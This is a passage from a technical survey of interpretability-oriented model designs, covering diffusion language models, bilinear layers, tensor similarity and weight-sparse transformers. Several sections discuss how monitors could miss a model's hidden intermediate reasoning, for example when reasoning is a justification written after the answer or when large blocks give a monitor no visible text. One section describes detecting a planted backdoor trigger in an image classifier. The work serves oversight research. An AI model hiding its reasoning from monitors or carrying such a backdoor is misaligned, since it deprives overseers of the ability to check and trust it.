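The second text is tidier but less informative, because it doesn't show DiffusionGemma's mistake, whereas Gemma 4's output still contains its own. Seeing DiffusionGemma's mistake requires a log of the steps. In the finished text, the reasoning also looks like a justification added after the answer, although it helped produce that answer.

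The model sometimes assigns high probability to an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning is complete, and then it rarely corrects the answer. Corrections are especially rare when they would change the number of tokens and shift all the later text.

#### Two sentences in the same place

The question about squares also produced two versions of the text. At step 3, before the model settled on 9, it gave roughly equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. A two-digit number takes one more position, so every later word had two possible positions. At step 4, the two-digit version lost nearly all its probability, and the rest of the sentence shifted one position earlier.

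An auditor looking at step 3 would see two plausible tokens at each position, but not which ones belong together. Two options at each of ten positions make 1,024 combinations, and only two of them may be sensible sentences. Those two are easy to guess here because one is a shifted copy of the other. Two different plans would be harder to separate. Engels and colleagues looked for a case where the model held two sequences with clearly different meanings, but found no convincing example.

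#### The missing 3

In the most striking example, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on the previous ones, like the Fibonacci sequence, but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. With the Fibonacci sequence, for instance, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model needs the 13 to calculate 21 but mustn't write it.

DiffusionGemma often solved this by first putting a 3 in the block, using it to work out the later numbers, and then replacing it with "Gold" once those numbers had settled. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but never appeared in the output. In some runs the replacement failed, and "Gold" remained the second or third choice.

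This 3 was easy to read, but a monitor could have detected it only with access to the intermediate steps, because it was not in the finished text. Showing a monitor every step would greatly increase the number of tokens it has to process, however. Even with one token per position, 12 steps produce 3,072 tokens for each 256-token block.

### Readable states, unclear process

These examples show how a model can have variable transparency without much algorithmic transparency. At any step, an auditor can list the leading tokens and usually understand them. To explain the next step, the auditor must also work out which tokens caused which changes. A token in ordinary text can influence only what comes after it, but in a block of 256 positions, each position can influence every position, including itself, which gives 65,536 possible connections per step.

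The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that the readable vectors preserve the model's algorithmic transparency. This overstates the evidence it cites. Engels and colleagues found the vectors mostly readable, but they concluded that the model's algorithms are harder to follow than those in ordinary models, and they explained only a handful of these algorithms.

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma first accepted each token in 600 answers, and measured how closely that order matched the tokens' positions in the text. A correlation of 1 means the model worked strictly from left to right, and 0 means it had no overall tendency to do so. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended writing. For JSON, a rigid data format, it was −0.04, so the model showed almost no tendency to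 work from left to right.

The record is incomplete because the program accepted about 25 tokens at once for mathematics, and their order within each group is unknown. The program also reversed earlier acceptances 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 answers had no reversals. Asaria and colleagues found that greater certainty was associated with correct answers in mathematics but not in factual recall, so an auditor can't treat the model's certainty as a general sign of sound reasoning.

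A diffusion model could reveal when its answer and its reasoning each settled, which ordinary text doesn't show. If the answer settles at the first step and the reasoning appears over the next ten, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Engels and colleagues suggest using this timing to study how often models produce after-the-fact justifications, but this remains a proposal.

### Sparse autoencoders for diffusion models

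Researchers have tested the tools that look inside the layers more on other diffusion models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. These models start from a block of blank "mask" tokens, not random ones, and pass only tokens between steps. For each model, the researchers trained 36 autoencoders across six layers, each with about 16,000 features, using 150 million tokens of text.

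Activations in a diffusion model depend on how much of the text is still masked, so the researchers took samples at many levels of masking and trained separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions. Some features were easy to describe, such as one that responded to the letters "ht" and another that responded to the Internet of Things. A language model given only these descriptions predicted where the two features would be active with 100% and 93% accuracy, respectively. Its accuracy was only 29% for a feature that supposedly detected the letter "e".

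Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse. In the early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes made them better. Even an improvement is a problem for an auditor, who wants the reconstruction to behave like the original.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues then steered the models by strengthening single features. They scored each attempt by how much more the feature's concept appeared in the text, with an adjustment for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable ordinary model, scored −0.02. In a middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher than Dream, 0.14 to 0.11. They strengthened the feature at each of 30 steps in the diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't establish that those models' features are cleaner.

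The autoencoder features also differed between decoding orders. On 800 school maths problems, Dream got 8% right when it filled in positions at random, and 56% and 59% right with two methods that start with the positions where it was most confident. With those two methods, features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing even after the program had fixed a token. An activation from one step may therefore not describe the same position at later steps. The comparison covers only three orders, so it only suggests a link between these feature changes and accuracy.

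An autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions, except in the deepest layer tested. Auditors might therefore be able to reuse most of their tools after a model is trained further, though perhaps not those for the deepest layer, where steering worked best.

#### Later work

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) extended the approach to four diffusion models, including Dream and LLaDA, and again found features with coherent meanings. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half their final strength after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, features emerged only in the last quarter of the process. Steering worked better when they concentrated it on the steps where a feature was forming. A probe for sentiment would find little if applied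 too early.

Activation patching also works on text diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a form of it to trace how LLaDA-8B recalls facts, then repeated the analysis on Dream-7B with 432 examples. In both models, early layers processed the subject of the fact, attention at the words describing the relation mattered most around layers 18 to 23, and the masked position became important only in the last few layers. The two models had different training data and architectures, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

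None of these studies covers DiffusionGemma, which uses random tokens and self-conditioning vectors. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work on its intermediate layers, and they list natural language autoencoders and patching across steps among the methods still to try.

### What the good result depends on

DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable largely because of how the model builds them. It turns its activations into probabilities over tokens, then mixes the tokens' embeddings, which pulls each vector towards directions that already correspond to words. The full-bandwidth transformer, by contrast, feeds back its top-layer vector without this conversion. Removing the conversion from a diffusion model would let more information through, but the top-eight and 3% tests would no longer apply in the same form.

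Training also affects how easy the vectors are to read. DiffusionGemma was converted from a finished Gemma 4 model that had learned from ordinary text, using less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4's own training. The last stage of the conversion rewarded good answers and pushed the model towards confident predictions, so that it would need fewer steps. Confident predictions allow little mixing, which probably made the vectors easier to read. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning on final answers alone could make the vectors much more opaque, even with the same architecture. They recommend that developers repeat the tests on every new model of this kind.

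Block size may be the easiest of these choices to overlook. With blocks of 256 tokens, any long piece of reasoning has to pass through finished text many times. A model with blocks of 4,096 tokens could fit a typical DiffusionGemma answer into a single block, and a monitor would have no finished text to read until the reasoning was over.

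## Replacing activation functions with bilinear layers

Designers can also change the non-linear steps inside each layer so that researchers can work out what the layer does from its weights alone. About two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

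The activation function is what blocks this kind of analysis, as Sharkey (2023) explains in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. A ReLU layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = m(x) \odot Wx,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. $Wx$ is linear and easy to study. But in general the only way to find $m(x)$ is to run the layer on $x$, and the answer applies to that input alone.

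A bilinear layer replaces the list of ones and zeros with a second linear function:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

The layer is still non-linear, because doubling $x$ quadruples the output. But the output is a sum of products of two inputs, and each product has a fixed coefficient. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one input can depend on all the others at once.

### From two matrices to a list of patterns

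Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be row $a$ of $W$ and $V$. Unit $a$ computes

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ai}\,v_{aj}\,x_i\,x_j.$$

The coefficients $b_{aij} = w_{ai}v_{aj}$ fully describe what the layer does. They form a third-order tensor, which is an array of numbers with three indices, in this case $a$ for the unit and $i$ and $j$ for the pair of inputs.

Researchers usually care about a direction $u$ in the output, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, more than about a single unit. Adding up the units' coefficients in the proportions given by $u$ leaves one matrix:

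$$Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^{\top}, \qquad u \cdot g(x) = x^{\top} Q x.$$

The entries $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ both multiply $x_ix_j$, so only their sum matters, and replacing each with their average changes nothing. This makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, which give

$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

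Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. Matching the pattern raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The patterns don't interact.

For example, a single unit with $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$ computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Its matrix before and after averaging is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

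The eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(0, 1)$, with eigenvalue −1. The first input therefore raises the output and the second lowers it, which is hard to see from $w$ or $v$ alone.

One bilinear unit can also compute XOR, because $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ gives the right answer for all four inputs. The unit's only non-zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(1, -1)$, which measures how much the inputs differ. The ReLU version needed two units and had three regions. The slope of the bilinear version still depends on the input, so each pair of inputs has a fixed effect but a single input does not.

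### Digits and mazes

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) calculated the eigenvectors for each digit in small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with one bilinear layer, and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. The negative ones were harder to describe, but mostly matched shapes that a 5 doesn't have. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

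Few of the eigenvectors matter. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% accuracy.

The eigenvectors can also reveal faults. In classifiers trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, where there is rarely any ink, which is a sign of overfitting. Without running the classifier, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a faint pattern that covered only the edge pixels and made the classifier misread digits.

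They also took up a public challenge to find the rule an image classifier had learned. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled a certain picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. A bilinear classifier that learned the same task had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of the same 1. But the researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and their method can't analyse the original network, which has ordinary activation functions.

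Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, extended this work from images to agents that learn by trial and error. On the easy versions of four video games, agents with bilinear layers scored as well as or better than ReLU agents. One agent, a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze, still solved nearly every maze after the researchers removed all but the most important eigenvector for each action from its last bilinear layer.

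Another of their results is weaker than it looks. The agent performed as well as before when they kept two eigenvectors per output channel in all the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image. But each channel computes a single product $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$, whose symmetric matrix has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, so keeping two removes nothing. The result for actions is more informative, because an action's score combines many products and its matrix had many sizeable eigenvalues.

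### Language models need help from a second tool

The middle of a language model has no ready-made list of output directions that people already understand, as a digit classifier does with its ten outputs. Pearce and colleagues therefore took output directions from sparse autoencoders, in bilinear language models with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters.

Their main example, from the smallest model, is a circuit that handles negation. When the context makes a word like "bad" likely and the current token is "not", the circuit favours words like "good" instead. It works like an AND gate, since neither condition has much effect alone. The eigenvectors show how a layer that only adds up squares can do this:

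$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If only one input is on, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both are on, the second square is zero and only the first remains. An AND gate should therefore have one positive and one negative eigenvalue of about the same size. The two largest eigenvalues in this circuit were 0.62 and −0.66.

Those two eigenvectors reproduced the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, so they account for a little under half of its variation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but the pattern seems fairly common. Across the features in the three models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 when the feature was active, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features.

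These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. Although computing the eigenvectors from the weights needs no data, choosing the direction does, and the autoencoder may still miss the concept an auditor cares about.

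### The cost in performance

Many open models, including Llama and Mistral, already use something close to a bilinear layer. Their SwiGLU layers compute $(Wx) \odot \mathrm{Swish}(Vx)$, where $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ and $\beta$ is normally 1. Removing the Swish function leaves a bilinear layer.

Sharkey reports that in models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. In models of about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU reached the same loss as bilinear layers with 6% less training. But each training step was faster with bilinear layers, so the losses were practically the same after equal training time (1.337 and 1.336).

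A developer could also convert a trained model by setting $\beta$ to 0, which fixes the sigmoid at 1/2 and turns Swish into the linear function $z/2$. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, and then trained it further on web text.

| Version of TinyLlama | Further training | Loss on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 2.559 |
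| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because further training on this kind of text also helps the original model. The remaining gap of 0.06 means the bilinear version gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average, even with nearly five times as much further training. But 500 million tokens is less than 0.02% of the model's original training data, and the loss was still falling. In a later experiment that lowered $\beta$ gradually, the gap was about 0.05 after both versions had trained on the same 400 million tokens.

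Conversion takes little compute, but it can't be used to audit the original model. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, so the developer would have to deploy the bilinear version for the analysis to apply. The converted model also keeps its ordinary attention layers.

#### Attention without softmax

Attention layers decide how much each token draws on earlier ones. They normally compute a score for each pair of tokens and pass the scores through softmax, which is another obstacle to exact analysis. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores and multiplies them:

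$$A = (Q_1K_1^{\top}) \odot (Q_2K_2^{\top}),$$

where each $Q$ and $K$ is a linear function of the activations. A transformer built only from such layers is a polynomial in its input.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers and ordinary or bilinear attention. Changing the MLP layers made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, and bilinear attention increased the parameter count by about 10%. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear models did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training code had been tuned for ordinary attention at exactly that size, and estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The comparison used only four models and one target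 loss, so it can't show how the gap would change with scale.

### Many layers make a very large polynomial

The equations so far describe one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs of the first, which are products of two inputs, so its outputs contain products of four inputs. The degree of the polynomial doubles with every layer, and 12 layers give degree 4,096. The number of peaks doubled in the same way each time a small ReLU network ran on its own output.

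Such a polynomial is too large to write out. With 512 inputs, the full tensor for two layers has $512^4$ coefficients per output, or about 69 billion. Working backwards with eigenvectors doesn't avoid the problem. Pearce and colleagues treated each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first layer and calculated a new set of eigenvectors for it. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, this gives 90,000 for each digit after two layers and 27 million after three.

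In their two-layer digit classifier, each digit usually had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer, so the rest could be ignored. For the digit 6, the positive branch responded to sharp lines found in a real 6, while the negative branch responded to vague 6-like shapes. They think a lookalike triggers the negative branch without triggering the positive one as strongly, which lowers its score. They don't expect the method to work for large models.

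Researchers can still compute some properties of the whole polynomial without writing it out, because each layer's weights are small enough to store and process one at a time. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses such a technique from a 2025 paper by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues on stacks of bilinear layers. The technique goes through two networks layer by layer and keeps only a table of how strongly each unit in one network overlaps with each unit in the other.

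### Comparing two networks by their weights

Comparing weights directly is unreliable, because two networks can have different weights and compute the same thing. For instance, swapping $W$ and $V$ in a bilinear layer does not change its output. Comparing behaviour avoids this problem but covers only the inputs tested.

Tensor similarity, the measure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose, compares the polynomials. For networks $f$ and $h$ with one bilinear layer, it is

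$$\mathrm{sim}(f, h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot h(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random inputs from a normal distribution. The score is 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. No sampling is necessary, because the averages follow from the weights. If each network has a single output, with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, then

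$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,h(x)] = \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB),$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

Suppose $f$ is the earlier example $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, and $h$ is a tampered version that adds $2x_3^2$. If $x_3$ is 0 in all the test data, the two networks give the same output on every test. Their matrices have 1, −1, 0 and 1, −1, 2 on the diagonal, so the averages are 4 for $f \cdot h$, 4 for $f^2$ and 16 for $h^2$. The similarity is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.5$, so it reveals the change that the tests miss.

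#### Detecting a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on a one-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers. Partway through training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelled those images 9. The classifier learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on normal test images was 81%. The researchers then compared versions of the classifier saved before and after the change. They measured how much more similar the versions were within each group than between the two groups.

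| What they compared | Difference between before and after |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing with the diamond gives the clearest signal, but an auditor wouldn't know to use it. Tensor similarity found the change without any images and traced it to the digit 9. It did not reveal the diamond, and it needed a clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

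A low score also doesn't mean that a change is malicious. When the researchers stopped showing a similar classifier the digit 9, it forgot how to recognise that digit, and the similarity for 9 dropped as well.

Part of the advantage comes from testing on random inputs. Feeding random noise to two ordinary networks and comparing their outputs would estimate the same quantity. The exact formula has no sampling error, which matters most for differences that a limited number of random inputs would rarely trigger.

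But noise is also unlike real data, so tensor similarity can pick up differences that never matter in practice. In tests on nine kinds of artificial data, its correlation with the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. For the ninth, in which one of the four numbers was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. Many of the weights there had no effect on the correct answer but still counted towards the score.

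#### A weaker guarantee for deep networks

Two networks with several layers can get a low similarity score even when they compute the same function. The algorithm averages over the order of the inputs separately in each layer, because doing so for the whole polynomial would take too much computation. For example, one network might compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another does the same with $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. Both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but their first layers have no products in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale.

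The largest network in the study was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLP layers. Only about 800,000 of its 2.9 million parameters were in the attention layers. Tensor similarity separated the model's training into distinct phases that the other measures did not clearly separate. All 101 saved versions came from one training run, so the experiment didn't test how well the method compares networks trained separately.

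### What the eigenvectors can miss

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but the features a network uses don't have to be, and they can't all be if a layer has more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer detects two features, one along $(1, 0)$ and the other at 45 degrees to it, and adds up the squares of their strengths. The eigenvectors of this layer lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. Together they reproduce the output perfectly, but neither is one of the features, so a researcher who interpreted them one at a time would describe two patterns that the layer doesn't detect individually.

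An eigenvector can also represent several things. Its match with the input is squared, so opposite patterns have the same effect. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to strokes slanting either way. In a one-layer language model, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, which might come before "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues suggest looking for sparse, non-perpendicular patterns in the tensor instead, but this would reintroduce some of the choices that eigenvectors avoid.

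Normalisation is a problem for the exact algebra because it divides activations by their size, and division isn't polynomial. This does little harm in a single layer, because if the input is divided by $r$, every term $\lambda_i(q_i \cdot x)^2$ is divided by $r^2$ and the relative importance of the eigenvectors stays the same. Across layers, the factor varies with the token and the input, so the network as a whole is no longer one fixed polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this by normalising only once, just before the output, with a single number calculated from the first token. The 500-million-parameter models weren't purely polynomial, because Riggs also normalised the vectors that produce the attention scores.

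Bilinear layers replace the activation step with a multiplication, so a bilinear transformer has about the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary one with the same number of layers.

There is no sign that anyone has demonstrated this approach at close to the size of current frontier models. The largest examples are the converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and uses ordinary attention, and Riggs's models, which are half that size and which nobody has yet explained from their weights. In an August survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this kind of structure to interpret language models. The performance results are promising enough to justify larger tests. The interpretability results are strongest for a single layer whose outputs people already understand, a setting far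 from that of a large language model.

### Ordinary transformers, one input at a time

Researchers can describe an ordinary transformer linearly without changing its design, but the description holds for only one input. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) run the model on a text and record the attention weights, the normalisation factors and, for each unit, the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, where $z$ is the unit's input and $\phi$ is the activation function. With these values held fixed, every step is linear, and multiplying the steps together gives one large operator from the input to the output.

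The XOR network shows the limitation. For the input (1, 1), both ReLU units are on, and fixing them on gives $2 - x_1 - x_2$, the linear formula that failed for (0, 0) earlier. The fixed ratios, which TensorLens gets by running the model, are the same $m(x)$ that made ReLU layers hard to analyse.

For nearby inputs, Atad and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If $T_X$ is the operator for input $X$, $F$ is the model and $\epsilon$ is a change to the input, then

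$$\lVert T_X(X + \epsilon) - F(X + \epsilon) \rVert \le \lVert T_X \rVert\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert + \lVert F(X + \epsilon) - F(X) \rVert.$$

This bound is weak. Its last term is the error from assuming that the output doesn't change, so the bound never guarantees that the operator is more accurate than that assumption.

The operator has been more useful in experiments, which used models of up to about a billion parameters. The researchers used it to find the most important tokens in a text. Masking these tokens changed BERT's final activations more than masking those chosen by older methods (a score of 0.158, compared with less than 0.09). The results for text-generating models were less clear. Memory is the main constraint, because a text of 128 tokens with 1,000 activations each needs an operator with about 16 billion entries.

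TensorLens could help investigators explain a particular incident in a deployed model. It couldn't have found the black diamond from normal images, because an operator built for one image describes only the units and ratios that image produced.

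## Sparse connections and named concepts as design constraints

A bilinear layer changes the non-linear step itself. Designers can also keep the usual activation functions and softmax but restrict which inputs these steps can combine. A unit in an ordinary transformer may take thousands of activations as input, so even a simple ReLU can make its response hard to describe. If the unit has only five or ten inputs, a person can check each one.

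### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers of this kind, similar to GPT-2, on Python code. After every update, the training program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It kept every weight at the start, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end.

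The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and the non-zero weights (edges) between them. Their pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node, and training penalises errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

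These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense (ordinary) models with the same pretraining loss. In the reverse test, removing only the circuit made performance on the task collapse.

#### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quote. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of the copied value determines which quote the model writes.

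The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of these neurons and channels have the same meaning across all the training text.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, and it led to a testable prediction. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages over all the tokens so far. In simplified numbers, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one bracket gives 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model failed on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the prediction concerns the whole model's behaviour on new inputs.

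#### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the general circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the abilities of frontier models.

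Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits. But OpenAI's researchers couldn't preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A review published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this limit and the extra computation as the main obstacles. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of their weights are zero, so they are far less sparse than OpenAI's.

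OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: making the training more efficient, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators (bridges) that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

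### Are the small circuits real?

A search for small circuits can find one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on most of the tasks tested, then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. The right answer was "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same phrase with a girl's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

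Some nodes also changed their role. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person in a sentence with two names. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender cases right, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

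Drori replaced the removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, since a powerful enough search finds whatever algorithm the researcher proposes.

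*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives sparse training some support, using a test that needs no pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight mattered near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

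On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed the test reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights more meaningful, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model have no short explanation. The test covered only the weights in MLP layers.

Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned image models trained with all their weights. The pruned models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges, but the models were not consistently easier to interpret.

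### Sparse attention at a lower price

It is much cheaper to restrict only attention, in a model that somebody has already trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every connection between two tokens. The gate for tokens $i$ and $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that attention already uses to compare them. Further training then solves

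$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$ and $\tau$ is the highest loss the developers will accept.

In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open. The target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original, so the sparse model gives the right token about 4% less probability on average. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the MLP layers are as hard to interpret as before, and the researchers trained OLMo on texts of only 512 tokens. The gates are also sampled randomly, so reproducing a run exactly requires the seed.

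Designers may not need a constraint to get small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a behaviour in an ordinary dense model. Their approach requires no special training, but controlling a behaviour with these neurons doesn't establish what else they do.

### Features that moved out of sight

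An older constraint shows how a model can become easier to read in one place and harder in another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in Anthropic's language models with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. This should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron.

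Evaluators had one or two minutes to find a common theme in the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, they found a theme for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. At the largest size, 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons from each model, the standard error of that last difference is about 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

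SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after it, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. But this step also restores spread-out features, as a layer of four neurons shows:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
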